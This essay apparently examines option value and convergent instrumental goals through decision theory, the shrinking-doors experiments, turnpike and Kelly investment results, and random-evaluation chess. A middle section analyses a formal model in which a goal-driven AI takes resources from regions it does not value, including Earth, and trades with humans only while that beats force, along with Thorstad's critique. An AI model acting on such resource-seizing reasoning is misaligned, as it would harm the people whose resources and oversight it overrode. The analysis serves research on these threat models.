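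Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 and a hamburger stand is worth 9 − 5 = 4. At a restaurant that serves both, u + v is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 9 for the hamburger, so she eats the vegetarian meal. Resisting the hamburger lowers the restaurant's value by 5, to 10 − 5 = 5. She would eat the same lunch at the vegetarian restaurant, but she would give up as much as 5 to go there instead. If the hamburger's temptation were 8 instead of 5, she would give in, and the mixed restaurant would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger stand.

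The diner's preferences are consistent. She can rank all menus, her rankings never go in a circle, and her preferences don't change between morning and lunch. An earlier approach, which the economist Robert Strotz started in 1955, treated such cases as a conflict between a present self and a later self with different preferences. On that view, removing an option can't make the person clearly better off, because one of the selves may object. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has only one set of preferences, and by that standard she is better off without the hamburger.

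Their formula follows from the usual conditions on rankings plus one they call Set Betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two menus combined must rank no higher than A and no lower than B. This condition is quite restrictive. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who may crave something sweet or something salty, but doesn't know which. Adding either snack to a healthy meal is a risk, and adding both may be worse than adding only one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and rule them out to keep their model close to the standard one.

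The inequality behind the larger-set argument assumes that each option has a single value, whatever else is available. Here a vegetarian lunch is worth 10 without a hamburger on the menu and 5 with one, so the example doesn't refute the inequality. Someone could keep the inequality by treating these as two different outcomes, but then the larger menu no longer contains everything in the smaller one, because it doesn't offer a vegetarian lunch without temptation.

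Deliberation can also make a smaller menu better, depending on whether the person can avoid deliberating. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) models people who are unsure of their tastes and can work them out, with effort, before they choose. They would rather find out which menu they will get before they start thinking. Suppose the diner choosing between fish and curry can work out their mood, but the effort takes 3 off the value of the meal. With both dishes available, thinking gives 9 − 3 = 6, but ordering fish without thinking gives 7. So they order fish, and the extra dish does them no harm.

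The smaller menu is strictly better only if the larger one imposes thinking that the diner can't skip. *The price of flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2013) models this by taking the value of a menu's contents and subtracting a penalty for thinking, which depends on the menu. If seeing both dishes forces the diner to deliberate, with a penalty of 3, the restaurant with both is worth 6 and the fish restaurant 7. In practice, people can probably skip some of the thinking but not all of it. A shopper can decide not to compare forty jams, but still needs at least a moment to notice that there are forty and decide to ignore most of them.

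Another reason for a smaller menu is that somebody may look back at the choice. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, give the example of a physician who is unsure about a patient, though not about her own tastes. Patients are equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2, and the treatments have these values:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established treatment | 10 | 1 |
| Standard treatment | 5 | 6 |
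| Experimental treatment | 14 | −2.5 |

Before choosing a treatment, she gets a report that either raises the chance of type 1 to 60 percent or lowers it to 40 percent. If only the standard and established treatments are available, she uses the established one after a favourable report and the standard one otherwise, for an average of 6. If the experimental treatment is also available, she uses it instead of the established one after a favourable report, and the average rises to 6.5.

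But afterwards everyone knows the patient's type, and somebody may ask why she didn't use the treatment that turned out best. With two treatments, she would have averaged (10 + 6)/2 = 8 with perfect hindsight, so she falls short by 2 on average. With three, she would have averaged (14 + 6)/2 = 10, so she falls short by 3.5. If blame or regret lowers her payoff by K for each unit of shortfall, the smaller menu is worth 6 − 2K and the larger one 6.5 − 3.5K. She should leave out the experimental treatment whenever K is greater than one third. She would still pick the treatment with the best average result from either menu, so the scrutiny affects only which treatments she wants to have available.

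In this model, an extra treatment does no harm if, for each type of patient, some treatment already on the menu would do at least as well. The extra treatment can still help a doctor who is unsure which type of patient she has, and nobody can use it to blame her later.

### Paying to keep doors open

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested whether people pay too much to keep options from disappearing. Players saw three doors on a computer screen. Clicking on a door opened a room, and each further click in the room paid a few cents drawn at random. Each player had a fixed number of clicks, and moving to another room used one without paying anything. For some players, all the doors stayed available. For others, each click made the doors to the other two rooms shrink by a fifteenth of their original width, so a door vanished for good if the player ignored it for 15 clicks. A single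 click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, some with more variation than others, but the players didn't know this. They switched rooms an average of 7.5 times when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when the doors could vanish. Compared with staying in one room, players lost 8 percent of their potential earnings with permanent doors and 14 percent with vanishing ones. The threat of vanishing therefore accounts for about 6 percentage points of the loss, or less than 20 cents per player, since staying in one room would have earned about $3. A popular account on Dan Ariely's website gives the loss as 15 percent, which includes the part that occurred even with permanent doors.

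Shin and Ariely don't count this loss as evidence of irrationality, because players had to visit the rooms to find out what each one paid. Their second experiment tested whether this need for information explained the switching. Some of its 105 players got 50 practice clicks, while others learned that all three rooms paid the same on average and saw a graph of the payoffs. Both kinds of information reduced switching overall, but neither detectably reduced the extra switching caused by vanishing doors. With fewer than 20 players per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction.

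Other details are harder to explain as learning. Players sometimes went to a room, clicked once and came straight back, which uses three clicks to get one more sample. This was rare, but players with vanishing doors did it more often, at 0.36 times each on average compared with 0.07 for players with permanent doors. Players with permanent doors stopped visiting their least favoured room after about 10 clicks, while those with vanishing doors kept going back until about click 27. If 10 clicks were enough for people to reject a room that would always be there, it is hard to see what the others were still trying to learn.

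A third experiment, with 86 players, tested whether people had overlooked the cost of switching. After 100 practice clicks, some players also paid a visible fee of 3 cents for each switch. The fee reduced switching somewhat, but players still switched 13.3 times on average with vanishing doors and 5.4 times with permanent ones. The paper describes the fee as doubling the cost of a switch. But it also lists the average pay in this experiment as 10 cents a click, which would mean the fee raised the cost by less than a third. The test was therefore probably weaker than the researchers thought.

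The last experiment, with 91 players, separated the wish for flexibility from a dislike of losing things. The rooms now paid different amounts, averaging 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. Some players could bring back a vanished door for a fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents.

| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.1 |
| Vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
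| Vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

If a door is free to bring back, a player loses nothing when it disappears, because one click still opens the room. A player who cared only about flexibility would therefore behave as though the doors were permanent. People switched far more than such a player would, and the size of the fee made no detectable difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that their players were mostly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear.

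The payoffs alone determine the best way to play, so the players' behavior is not evidence for or against keeping options open as a strategy. If someone knows that all the rooms pay the same on average and wants only to earn as much as possible, the other two doors have no option value. Every switch uses up a click and gains nothing, whether or not the doors vanish. An observer who assumed the players were maximizing their expected earnings would wrongly predict no switching once they knew this. It would also be wrong to conclude from their switching that any good decision-maker gives up clicks to keep doors open, since a maximizer would not.

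Later experiments found the same effect and showed that it varies with the situation. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, used nine doors and 300 clicks, with only eight people in each of four groups. They expected people to give up doors more easily with so many to look after. Instead, when the rooms all paid the same on average and the doors could vanish, people still switched about four times in the last ten clicks, with almost no time left to benefit. When the rooms paid clearly different amounts, players found the good ones and kept between one and three doors, compared with four to six when the rooms paid the same. People seem to have the most trouble giving up options that are hard to tell apart, even though losing one of those matters least.

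Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, defend the players by comparing them to an animal feeding on a patch of berries. The berries run out as the animal eats, so it has good reason to keep other patches available. Practising an instrument is different, because it gets more rewarding the more you do it, and keeping up several instruments gets in the way of playing any of them well. To test whether people respond to this difference, the researchers told 63 students about three casinos. According to rumour, the machines in one paid more the longer a player stayed, those in another paid less, and those in the third paid the same. In fact, staying had no effect on the payoffs in any of the casinos.

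In the casino with supposedly stable machines, students switched rooms 5.5 times when the rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when unused rooms could close. The threat of closure increased switching most when students expected the machines to run down, which is when a spare room would be most useful, but it also increased switching when they expected the machines to improve. Neth and colleagues suggest that the students may not have fully trusted the rumours, and that a general habit of keeping alternatives makes sense when few options come with a guarantee. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on how often options run down outside the laboratory, which the door games can't measure.

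Psychologists have also reported a related effect called the lure of choice. In 2003, Bown and colleagues found that people tended to prefer an option when it came with a further choice, even if the added alternative was plainly worse. *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* (Savage, 2024) is a recommendation about a registered plan to repeat those studies, which involved choices about nightclubs, savings accounts and casino spinners.

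## Building up wealth before deciding what it is for

A diner who can't predict their mood can book a restaurant that serves both dishes, or bring enough money to eat anywhere. Money serves so many ends that Bostrom listed resources among the things that would help almost any agent. Growth economists have a more exact result, known as a turnpike theorem. Under certain conditions, planners with quite different final goals make nearly the same choices for most of a long plan, even if each knows from the start what they want.

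### The fast road

Suppose a government has 100 units of capital, which grows by half each period. After ten periods it can turn the capital into ships, houses or wine, each at its own fixed rate. If it spends nothing before then, it will have 100 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 5,767 units. More capital means more of whichever good it wants, so the best plan for any of the three is to save everything until the ten periods are over, and someone who watched the first nine couldn't tell which good the government wanted.

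That case is easy because there is only one kind of capital. With several kinds, the planner also has to choose a mix. Suppose x machines and y units of fuel together produce 3√(xy) units of output, which the planner can divide between new machines and new fuel in any proportion. The old machines and fuel are used up. If a share s of the stock is machines, the stock changes each period by a factor of

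3√(s(1 − s)),

which is highest, at 1.5, when s is one half.

A planner starts with 90 machines and 10 units of fuel and wants as many machines as possible after ten periods. If she always keeps nine tenths of her stock in machines, the stock shrinks by 10 percent a period and she ends with 35. If she divides each period's output equally between machines and fuel until the last, and takes that entirely as machines, she ends with about 3,460. A planner who wants only fuel should follow the same plan until the last output, then take that as fuel.

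Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, calls the path of fastest balanced growth, on which all stocks grow in fixed proportion, by its standard name, the Neumann ray, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The turnpike metaphor comes from Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow (1958), in *Linear programming and economic analysis*. They compared the planner to a motorist who, on a long enough trip, saves time by driving to the turnpike, an American toll motorway, even if it is out of the way at both ends.

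Real planners can't change their mix of capital overnight, so they move to the balanced mix gradually and leave it gradually. The theorems limit how long they spend away from it. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proves such results by adding up what a plan loses in each period away from the best path. In the example, a planner whose mix is 60 to 40 or worse grows at most 0.98 times as fast as she could. Suppose that moving to the balanced mix and back would reduce her final stock by a tenth. Six periods at 60 to 40 would reduce it by more, since 0.98⁶ is about 0.885. So the best plan has at most five periods at 60 to 40 or worse, whether it runs for twenty periods or a thousand.

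In some economies, several mixes grow without any such loss. *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (McKenzie, 1963) first proves only that efficient plans come close to a set of production methods containing the Neumann ray, then adds conditions under which they come close to the ray itself. *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (Tsukui, 1966) shows that, for one class of technologies, efficient plans lie exactly on that set most of the time. Planners with different goals may therefore use different methods within the set.

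The planner who wants machines could change her mind about the final good at any time before the last period and lose nothing. That flexibility isn't why she holds half her stock as fuel, since nobody in these examples is uncertain about anything.

### When the road isn't worth taking

All this assumes that the planner cares only about what she has at the end. Suppose instead that she can consume her capital along the way, and that a unit consumed one period later is worth only δ times as much to her, where δ is her discount factor. If each unit consumed is otherwise worth the same, a unit left to grow for one period is worth 1.5δ. With a discount factor of 0.6, that is 0.9, less than the 1 she gets from consuming it now, so she consumes everything at once.

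A less extreme agent gets the same benefit from every doubling of what it eats. With no final date, its best plan is to save a share δ of its capital each period, so its capital changes by a factor of 1.5δ. An agent with a δ of 0.9 sees its capital grow by 35 percent a period, while one with a δ of 0.6 sees it shrink by 10 percent, even though both like the same good and have the same technology. McKenzie's 1976 theorems cover planners who consume along the way. Long plans from different starting points can still converge, but the path they approach now depends on what the planner values, so planners with different tastes can approach different paths.

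Capital may also suit some ends better than others. Suppose general capital grows by 50 percent a period, while the specialised kind that a particular goal needs grows by only 40 percent. At the end, a unit of general capital converts into 0.6 units of the specialised kind. General capital is the better choice only if

0.6 × (1.5/1.4)ᵀ > 1,

which takes at least eight periods. With seven periods or fewer, the agent should build what it needs directly. If the conversion rate were 0.1, general capital would need 34 periods to catch up, and if it were zero, it never would. Someone who wants the wild valley can't recover it with any amount of money from the dam.

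### Fastest growth when returns are uncertain

When returns are uncertain, the meaning of "fastest" is no longer obvious. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on heads with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and each win pays as much as the stake. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 20 percent per bet. But a single loss ruins the gambler, so the chance of having anything left after 20 bets is about 1 in 27,000.

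Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked at the growth rate instead. His gambler gets tips over a noisy communication channel, and at fair odds the highest rate at which the gambler's money can grow equals the rate at which the channel carries information. For the coin, a gambler who always bets a share f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

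0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth typically grows by 2 percent a bet. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the best share is 2p − 1.

Kelly's rule uses the logarithm because wealth after many bets is a product of many factors, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The average of many independent terms approaches its expected value, so a gambler who follows Kelly's rule for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than one who keeps to an essentially different rule. This looks like a turnpike for risky investment, since nearly every goal is easier to reach with more money.

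Paul Samuelson, one of the three economists behind the turnpike metaphor, accepted the mathematics but rejected the advice. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted as Samuelson, 2011), he agreed that the rule makes it "virtually certain" that one ends up richer. But this doesn't mean that the rule maximizes expected utility, however many bets one makes. For an agent whose utility is a power of wealth, x^γ/γ with γ other than zero, the rule is never the best one or even a good approximation.

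Fight Finance, a teaching site, describes a gamble from Samuelson in which each dollar becomes either $2.70 or $0.30 with equal chance. An investor must bet everything or nothing each round. Average wealth grows by 50 percent a round, but one good and one bad round together multiply wealth by 2.7 × 0.3 = 0.81, so typical wealth shrinks by about 10 percent a round. Someone who wants typical wealth to grow as fast as possible refuses the gamble. An agent whose utility is the square root of wealth accepts, because the average square root rises by a factor of (√2.7 + √0.3)/2 = 1.095 each round. This agent is right to accept even 100 rounds, with an 82 percent chance of ending up with less than it started with, because it values the few very good outcomes enough to outweigh the likely loss.

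Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that, over a long horizon, an investor with constant relative risk aversion behaves like a Kelly investor who expects the wrong mix of good and bad years. In the gamble above, nearly all of the expected square root of wealth comes from histories in which about three quarters of the rounds are good. For an investor with relative risk aversion of 2, the histories that matter are those with only one good round in ten. Both kinds of history become vanishingly rare as the number of rounds grows.

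These investors wouldn't give up even a small fixed part of their long-run growth rate for a perfect forecast of how often good years will come, because they already plan for the one mix of good and bad years that matters to them. The forecast may still have some value, but too little to affect the growth rate. With only two periods to plan for, the planner in the valley had much more to gain from her research.

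In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's rule, which recommends how much to bet, as a practical tool. He agrees that it maximizes only logarithmic utility and says its supporters never claimed otherwise. He also agrees that it can go badly, and describes a simulation in which investors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets that returned an average of 1.14 per unit staked.

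| | Lowest final wealth | Median final wealth | Runs out of 1,000 that ended ahead | Runs that grew more than a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 18 | 17,269 | 870 | 166 |
| Half Kelly | 145 | 8,043 | 954 | 1 |

Someone who needs a pension and someone who wants to found a university would probably choose different rows. Ziemba's defence does not refute Samuelson's point, as Ziemba more or less says himself.

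### Wanting wealth doesn't settle how to seek it

How much to put into a risky asset depends on the investor's relative risk aversion. Robert Merton gave a formula for the share in 1969, at the age of 25, in a dissertation that Samuelson supervised, according to the investment firm Elm Wealth (2017). Suppose the risky asset returns 5 percentage points a year more than a safe one on average, with a volatility of 20 percent. An investor with relative risk aversion R who puts a share f of their wealth into it gains 0.05f a year in average return. The risk takes away the equivalent of (R/2) × 0.2² × f². The difference is greatest when

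f = 0.05 / (R × 0.2²) = 1.25/R.

An investor with a relative risk aversion of 1, which is Kelly's case, puts 125 percent of their wealth into the risky asset, borrowing the extra 25 percent. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 puts in 25 percent. In Merton's model, the first investor's wealth typically grows 3.1 percentage points a year faster than the safe asset, and the second's grows 1.1 points faster. But if they never stop investing, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of falling at some time to half of what the safe asset alone would have given them, compared with 1 in 512 for the second.

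Both investors always want more money, however much they have. An observer who knew only this couldn't tell whether either would borrow to invest or keep three quarters of their wealth somewhere safe.

A long horizon does remove some differences between investors. Suppose each of the two starts with 100 and must pay a debt of 50 on the day they stop investing, and R describes their attitude to risk with the money left over. With a safe return of 5 percent a year, each puts enough in the safe asset to cover the debt and invests the rest using Merton's formula. The table gives the share of each investor's total wealth in the risky asset.

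| Years until the debt is due | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 13% |
| 30 | 111% | 22% |
| 60 | 122% | 24% |
| No debt | 125% | 25% |

With 60 years to go, less than 3 is enough to cover the debt, so each investor acts almost as though the debt didn't exist. The economist Hayne Leland named this effect the portfolio turnpike in 1972. As the horizon lengthens, investors with different utility functions come to hold the same portfolio today, provided the functions behave alike at high levels of wealth. The figures in the two columns never match, however long the horizon.

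Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011) state the two main conditions in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*. As wealth rises, the value of an extra dollar to the investor must come to resemble its value to someone with constant relative risk aversion, and safe investments must keep growing without limit. Nils Hakansson had shown in 1974 that, in a simpler setting, it is enough for the utility function to lie between two copies of the same power function, one shifted left and the other right by fixed amounts. Huberman and Ross (1983) showed in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* that the best portfolio converges as the horizon lengthens only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth rises. The converse also holds, with what they call important qualifications.

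Many ordinary goals fail these conditions. Someone with 100 who wants 400 in thirty years, and has no use for more, can put everything in the safe asset and end up with 432, so they should hold none of the risky asset. Over a longer horizon, the safe asset would exceed their target by even more.

Huberman and Ross also assume that the investor spends nothing until the end. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) allows spending along the way and finds that the turnpike property can then fail. If an investor's risk aversion about spending differs from their risk aversion about final wealth, the share they invest may still depend on how rich they are, even over an unlimited horizon.

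Even where the theorem holds, convergence may be too slow to matter. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) shows that the speed depends on how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble a power function and how quickly the price of a distant payment falls. In the table, that price falls by about 5 percent a year, and a visible gap remains after thirty years, which is most of a working life.

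When a manager invests for many people, their differences can matter less, but the result does not suit everyone. Guasoni and colleagues find that a retirement fund manager who maximizes a weighted sum of members' welfare tends, over a long horizon, to invest as the least risk-averse members would prefer.

### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to give a mathematical basis for Omohundro's claim that AI systems would acquire resources. Their model has the features a turnpike result depends on, because the agent cares only about the final state and resources from one place are useful in others.

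The model divides the world into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use resources up or produce new ones. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent gives a value to the final state of each region, adds the values up, and follows the plan with the highest total.

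Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region H, meaning that it values every state of H equally. A "cheap lunch" in H is a plan that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra ones. Let u be the highest value the agent can get in all the other regions without taking resources from H. The central theorem is that if a cheap lunch in H would supply the resources for a plan in the other regions worth more than u, then every optimal plan takes resources from H.

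The proof compares plans by what they get from the other regions, since H adds the same amount to every plan. A plan that takes nothing from H gets at most u from those regions. Taking the cheap lunch and using its resources there gets more, so a plan without it can't be the best. A further theorem shows that if the agent does care about H, but its best and worst states differ in value by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds when the plan that takes the cheap lunch gets more than u + Δ from the other regions.

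Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about region A, which contains one 1 and three 0s, but not about region H, which contains four 1s. Using only A, the agent can burn one 0 to change another, which leaves A with two 1s. If it burns three bits in H instead, it can change all three 0s and A ends with four. The agent therefore burns three of the four bits in H, even though its goal involves neither energy nor H.

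If each 1 in A is worth 1 to the agent and each 1 in H is worth w, the agent burns three bits in H when w is below one half, one bit when w is between one half and 1, and none when w is above 1. In the last case, it might burn bits in A to improve H if H had any 0s left.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to leave humanity alone because there are so many resources elsewhere. An agent that can mine the asteroids may still gain by also taking the resources on Earth. They also use it to answer people who expect machines to trade with humans, since the agent in the model trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

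Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results plausible and not very surprising. He compares an agent that doesn't care about people to himself grinding coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. For agents that do care about people, the result depends on how much weight they give to the region where people live, a weight the model takes as given. Designers might make that weight large, which would give the agent reason to move resources into the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even an agent that cares about a region will rearrange it to suit its own values, which are unlikely to match those of the people living there. Thorstad points out that this argument rests on claims about human and machine values that the theorems don't establish.

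The result depends even more on the assumption about cheap lunches. If reaching each bit in H took one unit of energy in the example, burning a bit would gain the agent nothing, and it would have no reason to touch H even when w is zero. The formal definition is stricter than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own example of a solar panel that takes energy to build and returns it later. Under the definition, the agent must get back everything it puts into the region at every step, so a panel that returned less energy than it used in its first year wouldn't count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attaches a similar condition about costs to the larger-set argument.

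Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, and that the agent strips a region "whenever doing so yields net resources". They find it implausible that Earth would fail this test, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. People have also managed to live off that surplus. But these figures measure only how much energy there is, not the resources needed to take it from people who object. The model treats such people as part of the environment and assumes the agent can already predict their reactions. The theorem covers what a well-informed maximizer does when taking resources yields a net gain, so whether it would yield one has to be established separately.

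## Chess played with random position values

Unlike the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a chess player faces an opponent who wants the opposite result and chooses every move to achieve it.

Most chess programs choose moves using a procedure called minimax. The program looks a fixed number of plies (moves by one side) ahead and scores each position it reaches at that depth. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions one ply later if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. The scores it starts from usually include a good deal of chess knowledge, such as how much a rook is worth.

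Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's position scores with random numbers. Such a program plays at random if it looks only one ply ahead, because each move leads to a single random number. But Beal and Smith found that it got rapidly stronger as it looked further ahead.

### The experiment

A deeper search could help simply because the program finds checkmates sooner. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes how Beal and Smith accounted for this with a control program. It searched just as deep and detected the same checkmates, but scored every unfinished position as zero and chose at random among moves with equal scores. Games stopped at 200 moves, with the win going to the side with more material, but few lasted that long.

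A program searching five plies won all 100 games against a random player, but the wiki's wording leaves it unclear whether this was the program with random scores or the control. A second set of games is easier to interpret. Both programs searched to the same depth and had the same knowledge of chess. They counted the pieces on each side, and one of them added a random number worth less than a pawn. At five plies, the program with the random number scored 63 percent against the other. When both programs followed each series of captures to its end before counting the pieces, it scored 97 percent.

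### Few replies for Black, many moves for White

Suppose White is choosing between two moves. One leaves Black 2 replies and the other leaves 5, and each of the seven resulting positions gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White gets the lowest score among the replies to the chosen move. The first move is better when the lowest of all seven scores is among the second move's five. Each of the seven is equally likely to be the lowest, so this happens with probability 5/7, or about 71 percent.

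A move that leaves the opponent m legal replies beats one that leaves n with probability n/(m + n). A check that leaves Black 3 replies will therefore beat a quiet move that leaves 30 about ten times out of eleven.

One ply deeper, White moves again and takes the highest score. If two moves each force a single reply, and one then gives White 5 choices and the other 2, the one with 5 is better with probability 5/7, by the same argument in reverse. The two effects can also combine. Suppose the first move leaves Black 2 replies, each followed by 5 moves for White, and the second leaves Black 5 replies, each followed by 2 moves for White. The guaranteed value is above x with probability (1 − x⁵)² for the first move and (1 − x²)⁵ for the second, and the first is better about 95 percent of the time. Both moves lead to ten final positions, so the difference comes entirely from how the choices are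 divided between the players.

In chess, a side's mobility is the number of moves available to it. In *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Levene and Fenner say that one move dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it leaves Black no more choices and White no fewer. They prove that the dominating move is at least as likely to come out best, and more likely if the number of choices differs at any turn. The proof assumes that, after a given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of choices.

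When neither move dominates, which one is better can depend on the distribution of the scores. In one of their examples, the first move leaves Black 2 replies, each followed by 3 moves for White, while the second forces a single reply, followed by 2 moves for White. If scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the second move is better 55 percent of the time. If there are only two possible scores, the first move does slightly better. It is best or tied for best in 211 of 256 cases, compared with 207 for the second.

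The program isn't keeping its options open, because it has all the scores before it chooses a move. 2 times in 7, it chooses the move that leaves the opponent 5 replies. In Levene and Fenner's version, it also draws new scores every turn, so it has no lasting plan that greater mobility could serve.

### Why mobility wins games

The theorem concerns numbers of moves, so it can't show that the program will win. To link mobility to winning, Levene and Fenner assume that a move is better the more it restricts Black and the less it restricts White. They think this is reasonable for chess, and cite Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between mobility and winning. In Othello, restricting the opponent while keeping one's own choices is a well-known strategy. Mobility in chess is also related to material, since a side that loses its queen usually loses many of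 its moves too. A program that favours mobility will therefore tend to keep its pieces, even without information about their value.

A deeper search doesn't always help. Levene and Fenner show that it helps if every move is either good or bad, if good moves give White far more choices and Black far fewer further down the tree, and if the search goes at least two plies deeper. They expect real games to meet these conditions only approximately.

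Minimax also assumes that Black is trying to reach positions with low random scores, but a real opponent doesn't know those scores and is trying to win. This false assumption still leads to moves that restrict Black, and those moves work because Black really does want White to lose.

Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, expected the same effect in essentially all games that people like to play. Go was a possible exception, because the number of legal moves is roughly the number of empty points, which is the same for both players and shrinks steadily whoever is winning. He thought that adding the number of captured stones to the random score might restore the effect, but he hadn't tried it. He also distinguished the effect from counting moves at the end of the search, because random scores reflect mobility at every depth of the tree. He guessed that in very deep searches, random scores might do better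 than a move count.

Chess programmers tried the idea informally in 2010 and got mixed results. In the online discussion *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Chan Rasjid, Mangar and Shawul disagreed about whether it worked. Chan Rasjid, who put his own Elo rating at about 1400, struggled against his random program and guessed that it played at 1600. Robert Hyatt reported that his program Crafty still played at about 1800 with random scores. Shawul's program scored only 2 percent in 300 games against the program TSCP, and he attributed its few wins to finding checkmates that TSCP had missed. He suspected that Crafty's strength came from the order in which it considered moves, with captures first. When he changed the order, Crafty played badly too, but this was a first attempt, and he said he didn't know Crafty's internals well.

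These programs also used shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves, which may work badly when the scores are random. Another programmer in the discussion, Álvaro Begué, proposed comparing random scores with zeros at the same depth, as Beal and Smith had done. He had also noticed the effect in tic-tac-toe. His program searched every game to the end, and when it gave draws random values, it usually opened in the centre, even though every first move leads to a draw with perfect play.

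In *Adding a random small number to the evaluation function*, Muller explains the effect as a kind of hedge. A program that can force many different final positions depends less on any single line of play, which might turn out much worse than it looked. This explanation is closer to the option value in the valley problem, because an ordinary program's scores are estimates and the program gets more information as the game goes on.

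### When the other player isn't an opponent

White gains from limiting Black's options because Black picks whatever is worst for White. Suppose instead that an agent can decide whether another person chooses from 2 options or 5, that each option has an independent random value for the agent, and that the person shares the agent's interests. The person then picks the option with the highest value for the agent. The larger set is better 5/7 of the time, or about 71 percent, because that is the probability that it contains the highest of all seven values. If the person's interests are unrelated to the agent's, their choice is effectively a random draw for the agent, and the number of options makes no difference.

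| The other person's interests | Agent's average when they have 2 options | Agent's average when they have 5 options | Chance that 2 options are better for the agent | Agent's gain from choosing among the 5 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the agent's | 0.333 | 0.167 | 5/7 | 0.667 |
| Unrelated | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| The same | 0.667 | 0.833 | 2/7 | 0 |

An agent that can't tell whether the other person is a friend or an enemy should give them the larger set if a friend is more likely. This holds only if every option has a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the larger set also includes a disaster worth −100. A friend will never choose it, but a 1 percent chance that the other person is an enemy lowers the agent's expected value by about 1, six times the 0.167 it would gain from giving a friend the extra options. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement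 Learning*, Li and Dennis raise a similar concern that training a team of artificial agents on a shared reward can concentrate power in one agent, whose failure or hostility could then ruin the result for the whole team. They argue for training that explicitly limits this concentration.

The last column of the table shows what the agent gains by taking the decision away from the other person. Even when their interests are unrelated, the agent gains a third of the scale. It therefore has a reason to make the choice itself, though it has no reason to reduce the number of options the other person has.

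That doesn't make power rivalrous in every case. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are all so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, so they all have absolute power, in his sense, at the same time. The example seems to depend more on the deference than on the shared taste. If they all had different favourites but were just as deferential, each could still get any pizza by being the only one to speak up.

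Tarsney thinks that when people want different things and won't defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one person can get what they want only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal. The table covers one case where it is, in which a single choice settles the outcome for both people. If they each ordered their own pizza and didn't care what the other ate, neither would gain by taking over the other's order.

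### Measuring power among several agents

In a 2021 project supervised by Alexander Turner, Stavrianos proved a result for games in which players have directly opposed interests. The project extends POWER, a measure that Turner and colleagues had devised for a single agent, which averages the reward the agent could achieve across many possible goals. In a game with several players, a player's POWER is the most reward they could get with everyone else's strategy held fixed, averaged over the goals they might have. Turner had at first considered measuring what a player could get if everyone else tried to minimize that player's reward. The final definition uses the others' actual strategies instead, so Tarsney's meek friends would all have high POWER.

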